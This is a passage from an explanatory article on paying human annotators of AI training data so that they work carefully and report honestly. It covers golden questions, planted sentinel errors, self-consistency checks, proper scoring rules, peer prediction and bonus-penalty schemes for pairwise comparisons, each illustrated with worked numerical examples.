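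*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes planting errors. In a random share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks, the assistant deliberately shows a wrong answer, and the annotator earns a bonus b for correcting it. The reward for effort then depends on ρ, which the developer controls, rather than on how often the AI fails by itself. In the example above, the annotator's best choice of effort is ρ × b. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, a bonus of $16 produces an effort of 0.8 at an average cost of 64 cents per task, however good the AI becomes.

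This works only if annotators can't recognize the sentinels without checking the work as they are supposed to. The safest sentinels are real mistakes that the AI made in the past and people corrected. Artificial errors are easier to produce in large numbers, but annotators may learn to recognize them. For numerical answers, the size of the error also matters, because a careful annotator may accept a small error as close enough, and a careless annotator will notice a large error at a glance.

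Planting errors is harder when annotators use their own chatbot, because the developer doesn't control what it tells them. The developer's only option is then to choose golden questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. If the chatbot in the bonus example got 70% of them right instead of 93%, it would pass the test 15% of the time, and a bonus of about $26 would be enough. Such questions become scarcer as models improve, and filling a dataset with them makes it less typical of what users ask.

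The researchers estimate that combining sentinels with a better choice of which items to label would cut the budget for a given precision by about 80% on election survey data and 70% on protein data. But their annotators were simulated and followed the effort formula exactly, so these figures are weak evidence of how real people would respond to planted errors.

The best-known experiment with real people, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people pay less attention when the AI is better. 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, and a randomly chosen group of them received recommendations from an algorithm. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with a 75% accurate algorithm, and 74.4% with an 85% accurate one. The more accurate algorithm didn't lead to better decisions.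 But recruiters who always accepted its advice would have been right about 85% of the time, so the recruiters who had it must often have wrongly overruled it. This failure differs from the one in the incentive collapse model, in which lazy people copy the machine.

### Why longer tests help slowly

A test with more golden questions is better at separating people from chatbots. With 1,000 comparisons, 100 golden questions and a pass mark of 94, the bonus needed to keep annotators from using the 93% chatbot falls from $3.35 to 67 cents per comparison.

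If annotators' effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging someone would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, just as the chance of misjudging whether a coin is biased falls with the number of flips. But annotators who know the test is accurate can also work out how much less careful they can be without failing it.

Suppose full care costs $20 over a long job of quick comparisons, and annotators earn a $25 bonus if they answer at least 80 of 100 golden questions correctly. Fully careful annotators would score about 95, pass almost every time and come out $5 ahead. Those who read 81% of the comparisons and flip a coin on the rest would score about 87, still pass 97.6% of the time and come out $8 ahead. Raising the pass mark to 90 makes almost complete care the best choice, but even fully careful annotators would then fail about 1% of the time through bad luck.

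Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that even the best pass-or-fail bonus leaves the developer worse off than if it could see annotators' effort directly. With n golden questions, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 questions to 400 reduces it by 56%. The loss arises because annotators dislike risk and want higher pay to make up for the chance of losing a bonus through bad luck. There would be no loss if annotators cared only about average earnings and the developer could set any wages it liked.

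Paying for each golden question answered correctly, with no pass mark, does better by this measure. A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so going from 100 questions to 400 reduces it by 75%. It also proves that no other contract has a faster rate. However, payment per question rewards lucky guesses. In the example with ten golden questions, the developer would have to pay $4.44 for each right answer, and a random clicker would collect $22. The developer can recover this money by lowering the base wage, but only if the base wage was at least $22.

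### Choosing golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for golden questions from their model. A golden question needs a near-certain answer, because if people split evenly on a question, a wrong reply doesn't show whether the annotator thought about it. It should also look like the other tasks, or annotators will make an effort only on the golden questions. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, since annotators may be able to identify a small set by sharing information.

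Writing so many questions by hand is laborious, so the researchers use an existing reward model to select them. The model estimates how likely people are to prefer each answer, and the developer keeps the comparisons with estimates furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove any bad questions. The researchers tried this selection method on six collections of preference data. In most of the collections, the model matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons with estimates furthest from 50%.

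This is a good way to catch random clickers, but it selects the questions that another AI system is most likely to get right, and sentinel tasks should be ones it is likely to get wrong. A developer worried about both random clicking and chatbot use has to find comparisons that are obvious to a careful person but difficult for a chatbot.

The researchers tested their golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs of answers to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions were ordinary comparisons that the reward model scored with more than 99.99% certainty. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence identifying them as attention checks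 and giving the answer to select.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven: passed both | Accuracy on the other seven: missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary comparisons separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones somewhat better. But the two gaps differ by about four points, which is less than a third of one question out of seven, and 45 people per group is a small sample for detecting a difference that small. The announced checks may also have confused careful people. In one check, the added sentence instructed annotators to select a reply that recommended posting hurtful comments about an ex-partner, although their general instructions were to choose the safer reply.

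The experiment compares two ways of finding out who is accurate. Both groups were offered the same bonus, so it doesn't show whether a bonus makes people more careful. The seven other comparisons had fairly clear answers too, so the results don't show how people who pass golden questions behave when the choice is close.

### Asking the same person twice

Close choices are also a problem for expert checks, in which a senior annotator labels some of an annotator's comparisons and the developer measures how often the two agree. If the public is split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers, and the expert is as likely as anyone else to prefer the more popular one, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for an annotator who flips a coin.

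Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how many answers an expert would have to check to identify annotators who give full attention to only 80 or 90% of their work. For three of the four datasets they examined, the number is between 100 and 500 per annotator, even if the expert knows exactly how opinion divides on every question. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would have to check a few hundred of them every week. A developer with that much expert time could have the experts do the labeling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

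Their alternative, self-consistency monitoring, shows annotators some comparisons twice and counts how often they repeat their choice. If an annotator gives full attention to a share η of the work and flips a coin on the rest, the two answers match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for honest people who change their minds. The formula doesn't depend on what anyone else prefers, so annotators with unusual tastes are at no disadvantage. The next table compares the methods for δ = 2%. The last column shows roughly how many checks it takes before the chance of failing a careful annotator and the chance of passing one who is careful 80% of the time add up to 10%.

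| Method | Match rate, always careful | Match rate, careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, public split 60 to 40 | 52.0% | 51.6% | 170,000 |
| Expert, public split 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| Same person twice | 99.0% | 89.2% | 50 |

The advantage depends on δ being small, and it may not be. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings, which suggests that some careful people have no settled opinion to repeat. A consistency bonus would penalize them for this.

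The method also assumes that careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be consistent without reading either one. Swapping the positions of the two answers the second time exposes people who always click on the left, but not those who choose by length. A chatbot that gives the same verdict both times would also pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the methods by calculation and simulation, so their results don't show how often real annotators take such shortcuts.

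### Where tastes differ

Golden questions have near-certain answers, and an annotator who has started reading a comparison can often tell whether it is one of the obvious ones. If it isn't, it can't be a golden question, and thinking about it further earns nothing. Suppose 60 of the 100 comparisons in the bonus example are obvious and take 10 cents' worth of effort each, while the other 40 are close and take 35 cents' worth. Full care costs $20, as before. An annotator who spends 10 cents' worth of effort on every comparison, answers the obvious ones and clicks at random on the close ones has the same 91.4% chance of passing at a cost of only $10. Raising the bonus doesn't help, because both strategies win it equally often. The requirements that golden questions have near-certain answers and be typical of the dataset therefore conflict when the dataset also contains close comparisons.

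Developers often need human opinions most on the close comparisons, since an existing reward model can already predict the answers to the obvious ones. A developer could put some close comparisons in the test and treat the majority view as correct, but this would give annotators a reason to lie. Suppose three of the ten golden questions are matters of taste, and an honest, careful annotator shares the majority view on each with probability 70%. That annotator passes the test 64% of the time. An equally careful annotator who answers those three by guessing the majority view, and is right 95% of the time, still passes 91.4% of the time. With a $22 bonus, hiding one's own taste raises expected pay by about $6.

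Self-consistency monitoring doesn't create this pressure, and it gives people a reason to read the close comparisons. But annotators earn the same for any view they can repeat. Someone who reads everything and always chooses the answer that flatters their party will pass both this check and a test of obvious golden questions. Rewarding an honest opinion on a matter of taste requires a way to score it without an answer key.

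## How can honest answers be rewarded when nobody knows the right one?

Economists and computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, mostly for product reviews, surveys and student peer grading. They started from the older, easier problem of how to pay a forecaster whose forecast will eventually prove right or wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are good and the rest are bad. A rater who reads an answer carefully judges it correctly 70% of the time, and raters make mistakes independently. Out of 100 answers, the rater will judge 38 to be bad: 14 of the 20 bad ones and 24 of the 80 good ones. Since 24 of those 38 are good, a rater who judges an answer to be bad should still think there is a 63% chance that it is good.

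Now suppose the developer asks this rater for the probability q that the answer is good, and will later learn the truth. One simple rule pays the rater whatever probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, an honest forecast of 63% earns 0.53 points on average, but a forecast of 100% earns 0.63, so raters gain by exaggerating. The quadratic scoring rule removes this temptation by charging for extreme forecasts:

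score = 2 × (probability given to the actual outcome) − q² − (1 − q)²

If the rater's real belief is p, the expected score works out to

p² + (1 − p)² − 2(p − q)²

The forecast q appears only in the last term, which penalizes any difference between q and p. The rater avoids this penalty by reporting q = p.

| Forecast that the answer is good | Score if good | Score if bad | Expected score at a real belief of 63% |
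|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 63% (honest) | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.26 |

Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. Another is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) points out that these rules make accuracy the best strategy whatever anyone else reports. They also reward the effort of forming a view. Someone who hasn't read the answer can do no better than forecast 80%, which scores 0.680 on average, while a careful reader averages 0.715.

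### Paying for agreement

When the right answer isn't known, the developer can only compare a rater's answer with those of other raters. The simplest option is the matching rule, known as output agreement, which an early image-labelling game used. It fails for people with unusual taste, and it can also fail for people with ordinary taste. Suppose each match earns one point.

Of the 38 answers that one rater finds bad, a second careful rater will find only 17 (44.7%) bad. A rater who finds an answer bad therefore expects 0.447 points for saying so and 0.553 for saying "good". If all raters reason this way, the developer receives only "good" ratings.

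That is a loss even though each rater's best guess is that the answer is good, because the developer wants to know what each rater found and can combine the findings itself. If three raters independently find an answer bad, the probability that it is bad rises from 20% to 76%. The developer would not learn this if all three reported their best guess of "good". A truthful report here is therefore what the rater found on reading the answer, before adjusting for how common good answers are.

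Output agreement works when raters expect their own finding to be the most common one among their peers. Faltings and colleagues consider this assumption too strong in many cases. For example, a customer who has a bad experience with a highly regarded product may conclude that it was a bad sample.

### Scoring the forecast behind a report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, which keeps the rater's task simple and still uses a proper scoring rule. The rater only says "good" or "bad". The developer works out what someone with that judgment should expect a peer to say, and scores this implied forecast against the peer's actual report.

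In the example, a report of "good" implies a 66.1% chance that the peer will also say "good", and a report of "bad" implies a 55.3% chance. The quadratic rule turns these forecasts into a fixed table of payments.

| Rater's report | Peer says "good" | Peer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.771 | 0.125 |
| "Bad" | 0.600 | 0.389 |

A rater who says "bad" earns more if the peer says "good" than if the peer agrees, because disagreement was more likely. A rater who found the answer bad expects 0.506 points for saying "bad" and 0.482 for saying "good". A rater who found it good expects 0.552 points for saying "good" and 0.528 for saying "bad". Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and raters who trust the developer's arithmetic don't have to calculate anything.

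The differences are small, but the developer can multiply all the payments by a constant. If careful reading costs a rater 20 cents, each point must be worth about $22 for reading to pay better than saying "good" without looking. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough constant always exists. The developer can then limit the expense by subtracting a fixed sum from every payment, since that doesn't change which report pays best.

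A bigger problem is that honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If everybody always says "good", each rater earns 0.771 points every time without reading anything, while honest raters average 0.534. Changing the point values doesn't fix this. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that with two raters, two possible answers and a single task, any scoring rule that uses only the reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

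Miller and colleagues foresaw collusion. They suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern of ratings looks suspicious. They also show how to fund each rater's payment from another's, so that raters can't collude to make them all richer at the developer's expense. But raters who all agreed to say "good" would still save themselves the effort of reading. For questions with two possible answers, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, choose the scoring rule and modify the payments so that truth-telling pays more than any other equilibrium. Like the original method, theirs requires the developer to know in advance how likely each finding is and how raters' findings are correlated.

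### When raters and developer disagree about the odds

Raters have to share these beliefs too. Suppose the developer sets payments on the assumption that 80% of answers are good, but one rater has come from a harder project and thinks only half are. After finding an answer good, this rater thinks there is a 58% chance that a peer will say "good". Under the payment table, reporting "good" counts as forecasting a 66.1% chance of that, and reporting "bad" counts as forecasting 55.3%. The second forecast is closer to 58%, so the rater expects 0.511 points for lying and 0.500 for telling the truth. This rater expects to score highest by calling every answer bad.

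Miller and colleagues reply that the developer can usually estimate the odds from past ratings, and that most raters will trust those estimates. Raters who don't trust them could also state their own beliefs, preferably before seeing the item. Faltings and colleagues are less hopeful. They know of no scenario in which people can reasonably be expected to hold the same beliefs after making their observations, though they think shared beliefs beforehand are realistic in many settings.

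Later mechanisms try to work without the developer's prior knowledge. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) distinguishes two approaches: asking raters how they expect others to answer, and having each rater do many similar tasks.

### Surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, took the first approach. Everyone answers two questions: what is your own answer, and what share of people will give each answer? The score has two parts. For someone who gives answer k, it is

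ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

xₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and yₖ is the geometric average of the shares people predicted for it, which gives very low predictions a large effect. The second part compares the person's own prediction pⱼ for each possible answer j with the actual share. It is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule, weighted by α.

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), an answer that half the population gives is surprisingly common if the average prediction was 25%, and surprisingly uncommon if it was 75%. The answer scores 0.69 in the first case and −0.41 in the second.

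In the chatbot example, raters who find the answer good predict that 33.9% of people will say "bad", and raters who find it bad predict 44.7%. With a very large group of honest raters, the first part of the score is as follows.

| The answer is really | Share saying "bad" | Average prediction for "bad" | Score for "bad" | Score for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 37% | −0.20 | 0.11 |
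| Bad | 70% | 41% | 0.53 | −0.66 |

A rater who finds the answer bad gives the first row a 63% probability. But the second row affects the expected score more, because "bad" would then be far more common than predicted. The rater expects about 0.07 points for saying "bad" and −0.17 for saying "good". So honest raters do better even when they believe they are in the minority, a property that output agreement lacks.

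This happens because a rater's own judgment of the answer affects their prediction of what others will say. A rater who finds the answer bad expects 44.7% of people to agree, but also expects many others to find it good and so predict a lower figure. To this rater, "bad" is therefore likely to be more common than the group predicts. The same reasoning applies to "good" for a rater who finds the answer good.

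Prelec's proof assumes a very large group whose members all start from the same beliefs, though the developer doesn't need to know what those beliefs are. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates the result that, under these and two more technical assumptions, truth-telling is an equilibrium, and the first part of the score is higher on average than in any other equilibrium. The second part of the score can cancel that advantage. When α is 1, the whole group's scores always add up to zero, so raters who agree to give uninformative answers lose no money as a group and avoid the work of reading.

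Group size is the main obstacle in AI training. In 2022, for example, OpenAI's contractors mostly rated comparisons that nobody else rated. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts Prelec's method to training language models, notes that answering truthfully is still the best strategy in a finite group if the group is large enough. But the required size depends on the raters' initial beliefs, which the developer doesn't know. The incentive also weakens when everyone already knows how people tend to answer, because few results can then be surprising.

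Other researchers have adapted the method to small groups. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) write in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that the best-known version still lets raters earn the maximum by blindly agreeing. Shnayder and colleagues also object to all such designs on practical grounds, because predictions are cumbersome to collect and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

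### Subtracting the agreement that proves nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh took the second approach, which needs only two raters per task and no predictions. They pay raters for how much more often they agree when rating the same answer than when rating different ones. This difference is positive for careful raters but zero for two raters who always say "good", because they agree even when one is rating a poem and the other a tax question.

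In the simplest version, two raters both judge answer 1, the first also judges answer 2, and the second also judges answer 3. Each earns a point if their reports on answer 1 match, and loses a point if the first rater's report on answer 2 matches the second's on answer 3. The raters don't know which answers will be used for the reward and which for the penalty. Over a whole job, every report counts once towards a reward and once towards a penalty.

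A peer says "bad" about 38% of all answers and "good" about 62%, which gives the expected penalties in the next table.

| Rater found the answer | Report | Expected reward | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | "Bad" (truthful) | 0.447 | 0.380 | 0.067 |
| Bad | "Good" | 0.553 | 0.620 | −0.067 |
| Good | "Good" (truthful) | 0.661 | 0.620 | 0.041 |
| Good | "Bad" | 0.339 | 0.380 | −0.041 |

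Saying "good" still matches the other rater more often, but it also brings more penalties. Honest and careful raters earn 0.0512 points per task on average. Raters who always say "good" earn one point and lose one point every time, so they end with zero. Tossing a coin also earns zero on average, whatever the coin's odds and whatever the other rater does.

Each point must now be worth at least $3.91 to cover 20 cents' worth of careful reading. The scores are also noisy, so an honest and careful rater has roughly a one-in-five chance of a total below zero after 100 tasks. Averaging the penalty over more tasks would reduce this noise but not remove it. Miller and colleagues warned that, under their own method, honest raters who lose money may blame their honesty when the cause was chance.

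The correction also makes raters' beliefs matter less. The rater who thinks that only half of all answers are good expects a peer to say "good" 58% of the time about an answer that looked good, and 50% of the time about answers in general. This rater therefore expects to earn 0.08 points by telling the truth, whereas the payments of Miller and colleagues made lying more attractive. The rater only has to believe that a peer is more likely to find an answer good if the rater does.

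Faltings and colleagues get a similar result using division instead of Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction. The Faltings rule pays raters for agreeing, and pays more when the shared answer is rare in past reports. If "bad" makes up 38% of those reports, a match on "bad" pays 1/0.38 and a match on "good" pays 1/0.62. A rater who finds an answer bad expects to earn 1.18 by reporting "bad" and 0.89 by reporting "good".

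Prelec's idea and the cross-task correction protect a rater who happens to be in the minority on a particular answer, but none of this helps a rater whose tastes are systematically opposite to those of their peers. Someone who likes blunt answers when most people like gentle ones will match a peer's rating of the same answer less often than a peer's rating of a different answer. This person loses money by being honest and could gain by reversing every report.

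### What "strongly truthful" means

For questions with two possible answers, the mechanism of Dasgupta and Ghosh is strongly truthful, meaning that no combination of strategies earns the raters more on average than both telling the truth, and that they can otherwise earn as much only if both relabel their answers in the same way. This is a stronger guarantee than having a truthful equilibrium, since other equilibria could pay more than the truthful one. The mechanism isn't strategyproof, because a rater whose peer always says "good" gains nothing by reading what they are rating.

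Because of the exception for relabelling, two raters who both call every bad answer "good" and every good one "bad" earn the same 0.0512 points as honest raters. Shnayder and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter in practice, since the raters would have to coordinate and would gain nothing. A developer who knows that most answers are good would also notice the reversed labels.

With more than two possible answers, the guarantee can fail. Suppose raters grade answers from one to five. A rater who would give a one has reason to expect a one or a two from a peer. Both raters can then earn more by agreeing to report "one" whenever they think the grade is one or two. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scoring, raters are sure to earn the most by being truthful only if, whatever grade a rater has in mind, a peer is less likely than usual to choose any other grade. Shnayder and colleagues checked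 this condition on 325,523 assessments that students on online courses had given each other's work. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two different reports as a match if they tend to occur together, so raters have no reason to merge a one and a two themselves. It is "informed truthful", meaning that no strategy earns more than telling the truth and strategies that ignore the task earn strictly less. But some dishonest strategies that do require reading the task may earn as much as the truth. If "ape" and "monkey" always occur together, a rater who has seen an ape loses nothing by saying "monkey". Shnayder and colleagues also prove that in some situations no scoring of this kind can be strongly truthful. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*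 (2020) reviews later mechanisms that are strongly truthful for more than two answers under different conditions.

Both guarantees assume that raters care only about their payments. Shnayder and colleagues exclude raters who care what happens to their reports, such as a restaurant reviewer who wants to send the place more business. Miller and colleagues suggest offsetting such interests with larger payments. Under the cross-task rule, a rater who found an answer bad gives up 0.135 points by calling it good. If the lie is worth 50 cents to the rater, a point must be worth more than $3.71 to prevent it. This is feasible when such interests are small and the developer knows roughly how large they are.

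### The shortcut everyone can see

Although blind agreement earns nothing under the cross-task rule, it remains an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a small number of trustworthy people can remove it. If the payments are large enough and there is any chance that a rater's peer is someone who reads carefully and reports honestly, reading and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium, even if the developer doesn't know who the trustworthy people are. For example, if one peer in a hundred is trustworthy and the others always say "good", a rater who starts to read carefully gains only a hundredth of 0.0512 points per task, so each point has to be worth $391.

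This result depends on Dasgupta and Ghosh's assumption that people who make no effort know nothing about the answer and can only guess. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) object in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that real items have features anyone can see at a glance, such as an essay's length or number of grammatical mistakes. Raters can use these features to agree with each other on each item without judging its quality.

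Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and raters agree to call the long ones good and the short ones bad. Their ratings match on every shared answer but on only half of the unrelated ones, so each rater earns 0.5 points per task. Careful, honest raters earn only about a tenth of that, and this strategy takes no effort. The cross-task correction doesn't remove the raters' agreement because that agreement depends on the individual answer, just as honest agreement does. Raters who all paste their work into the same chatbot would produce the same pattern without making a pact.

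Gao and colleagues prove that any mechanism that relies only on raters' reports, without prior information about how honest findings are distributed, will in some situations pay raters more for reporting a shared signal that takes little effort to observe than for reporting the truth. This happens because the reports alone don't show which of the two the raters are reporting.

Shnayder and colleagues reply that honest reporting still earns the most if careful raters' findings agree strongly enough and vary enough from task to task. If half of all answers were good and raters were right 90% of the time, honest raters would earn 0.32 points per task. Raters who instead reported a feature that only 5% of answers have, such as an obvious typo, would earn just 0.095. But if half of the answers had the feature and everybody saw it identically, reporting it would earn 0.5, the highest average score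 possible with two possible ratings, so honest raters could not earn more.

Gao and colleagues conclude that a developer with some access to the truth should use it directly. They propose that a trusted evaluator check a random share of the raters' answers, with rewards based on those checks and a fixed payment for the rest. Suppose the evaluator is always right, and the developer scores raters against the evaluator in the same cross-task way. On average, a careful rater earns 0.128 points per checked answer, and a rater who judges by length earns nothing. If 10% of answers are checked, careful reading pays when each point is worth at least $15.63. That holds whatever the other raters do, so raters can't undermine it by colluding.

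The developer would do worse by using peer scores for the other 90%, because those scores would reward the length pact. For honest raters to earn more than the pact's members, the developer would then have to check about 78% of the answers, and slightly more once the effort of reading is included. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They compare peer mechanisms with direct checking, which needs a certain number of checks to make truth each rater's best choice regardless of what the others do. All the peer mechanisms they knew of that need no advance knowledge require at least that many checks to make truth the best equilibrium for everyone.

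Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected random checks as too wasteful at the necessary scale. The two positions differ partly because Gao and colleagues minimise the number of checks and treat rewards as free. That approach suits grades and points better than wages, because rare checks require large bonuses. Their criticism also matters less where raters can't agree on a shortcut or where the shortcuts are unreliable.

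Direct checks are also weaker on close matters of taste, even if the developer replaces the expert with a randomly chosen person it trusts to be honest. If the public splits 60 to 40 on every comparison and neither option is favoured overall, a careful, honest rater again agrees with that person only two percentage points more often than chance, and so earns 0.02 points per check. If the developer checks 10% of the comparisons, each point must be worth $100. Peer scoring also gives a careful rater only 0.02 points per comparison, but it can score every comparison without a check, so $10 per point is enough.

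## Does peer scoring work for comparisons of AI answers?

Cross-task scoring, which subtracts agreement on unrelated tasks, assumes that the tasks are interchangeable, but comparisons aren't because two of them can share an answer. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B has learned something about how other people will compare A with a third answer, C. If everyone ranks the three answers in the same order, this person should expect a peer to prefer A to C two times out of three. Agreement on that second comparison therefore partly reflects real information about the answers, and subtracting it as a penalty removes some of what the developer wants to reward.

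Cross-task scoring also needs two people to judge the same item, but OpenAI had most of its 2022 comparisons judged by just one contractor each. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) instead score each comparison against two others that share answers with it, so no two raters have to judge the same pair.

### Scoring one comparison with two others

Suppose one rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. Each report counts as +1 if the rater chooses the first answer named and −1 if they choose the other. The first rater receives

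payment = s₁ × s₂ − s₁ × s₃

The bonus-penalty payment rewards the first rater for matching the second rater's report and penalizes them for matching the third's. If answer A is better than answer B, then A is probably strong and B probably weak, so other people will tend to prefer a third answer, C, to B but not C to A.

If all three raters share one ranking and the first rater prefers A to B, the third answer is equally likely to rank first, second or last.

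| Shared ranking | Second rater (C or B) | Third rater (C or A) | Pay for reporting A (truthful) | Pay for reporting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | C | C | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | C | A | 2 | −2 |
| A, B, C | B | A | 0 | 0 |
| Average | C two times in three | C one time in three | 2/3 | −2/3 |

Only the middle row affects the rater's pay. In that row, the lie completes a circle, because the three reports together rank B above A, A above C and C above B. A rater loses two points only when their report completes such a circle, and telling the truth makes this as unlikely as possible.

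Real raters are less consistent. If they agree with one another 73% of the time, as OpenAI's contractors did, and all pairs are equally hard, honest raters average 0.31 points instead of 0.67. Raters who click at random average zero. If raters need an extra 20 cents to read carefully rather than click at random, each point has to be worth at least 65 cents. The developer can add two points to every payment so that nobody owes money, without changing the incentives.

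The method requires extra comparisons. A developer who only wants to know whether people prefer A to B also has to pay for comparisons of C with each of them. Chen and colleagues show that the total never has to exceed six times the original number, and the developer can also use the extra comparisons to train the reward model.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C by a larger majority than in either of those comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula has this property. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A beats B 73% of the time and beats C 88% of the time.

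Chen and colleagues also assume that each answer is equally likely to be preferred before anyone reads them, and that all raters draw their judgments from the same distribution. From these assumptions they derive a condition they call uniform dominance. It means that whichever answer the first rater prefers, the second rater's report is more likely than the third's to match that preference. In the example, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

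Under these conditions, reporting truthfully is each rater's best choice if the others do the same. Among equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy, truthful reporting pays the most, tied only with everyone reversing every report. If everyone always picks the first answer named, the bonus and the penalty cancel and nobody earns anything. Equilibria in which raters follow different strategies might pay more, but Chen and colleagues consider them unlikely because they would require complicated coordination.

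The payment formula is also essentially the only one that works wherever uniform dominance holds. Any other formula that does so is the same one multiplied by a positive constant, plus an amount that depends only on other people's reports.

A weaker form of transitivity isn't enough. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. This might happen if A and B differ only in accuracy, while A and C also differ in tone and length, which makes the choice harder. If each answer was equally likely to be in any position beforehand, an honest rater would lose 0.21 points on average and a liar would gain 0.21.

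### The rater with the opposite taste

A more serious difficulty is that raters may want different things. A rater who prefers A to B and knows that their taste is the reverse of everyone else's can infer that the others rank B above A. The others will therefore prefer C to B one time in three, and C to A two times in three. This rater now loses 2/3 of a point on average by telling the truth and gains 2/3 by lying, so they do best by reversing every report.

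Chen and colleagues give a similar example about phones, where early adopters want the newest technology and late adopters want stability and a low price. An early adopter whose pay depends on the answers of two late adopters may have a reason to misreport.

The same problem can arise when the minority is larger than one person. If 20% of raters have the opposite taste and the developer picks peers at random, an honest member of the majority averages 0.4 points and an honest member of the minority averages −0.4. Once everyone in the minority has learned to lie, the developer sees unanimous support for answers that a fifth of the raters dislike. A reward model fitted to the honest 80–20 split would put the popular answer 1.4 points ahead, while one fitted to the unanimous data would widen the gap as far as the training procedure allows. Agreement between raters would also have risen from 68%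 to 100%, which a developer could easily mistake for better work by the raters.

When raters represent the public, a rule that pays them to hide disagreement defeats the purpose of asking them. It matters little when they are checking which of two programs runs, because they all want the same thing. Chen and colleagues think their assumption is reasonable for the quality of language model outputs but may fail for political opinions. Many comparisons of AI answers involve both quality and political opinion. For example, two replies to a question about abortion or immigration can be equally accurate and differ mainly in emphasis.

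Raters with ordinary tastes can face the same temptation on a particular pair. A rater may prefer a blunt answer to a polished one but be 80% sure that others would rank the polished one higher. This rater would score 0.4 points less on average by answering honestly than by misreporting. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that a rater's own verdict is their only evidence of what others think.

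One remedy is to score people against others like them. Chen and colleagues extend their payment to social networks, where a person gains by matching a friend's answer and loses by matching a non-friend's. Someone with unusual taste can then answer honestly without expecting to lose by it, if their friends share that taste. This fails if two non-friends share so many friends that they agree more often than friends do. A developer also rarely knows which annotators are friends. It could group them by their past reports, but annotators who understood the system could then choose their future peers by what they report now.

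### Paying for agreement on whole rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for raters who rank several answers at once, as OpenAI's contractors did. For every pair of answers, a rater gains a point if a peer puts the two in the same order and loses a point if the peer reverses them. If one rater reports A, B, C, D and another reports A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so each earns four points. The number of pairs on which two rankings disagree is called the Kendall tau distance.

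This is output agreement applied to pairs. With good-or-bad ratings, raters can simply choose the more popular label, but a comparison of two answers that looked equally promising beforehand has no such label. A rater who finds A better than B should expect a peer to agree more often than not.

The guarantee is stronger than for the bonus-penalty payment. If peers are honest, telling the truth raises a rater's average score and also gives them at least as good a chance as any lie of reaching any given score, with a better chance of reaching some scores. This property is called stochastic dominance. Suppose a rater ranks three answers, A, B and C, and a peer's ranking is half as likely for each pair it orders differently from the rater's.

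| Score against one peer | Chance of at least this score, reporting A, B, C (truthful) | Chance of at least this score, reporting B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 19% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| −1 | 95% | 90% |

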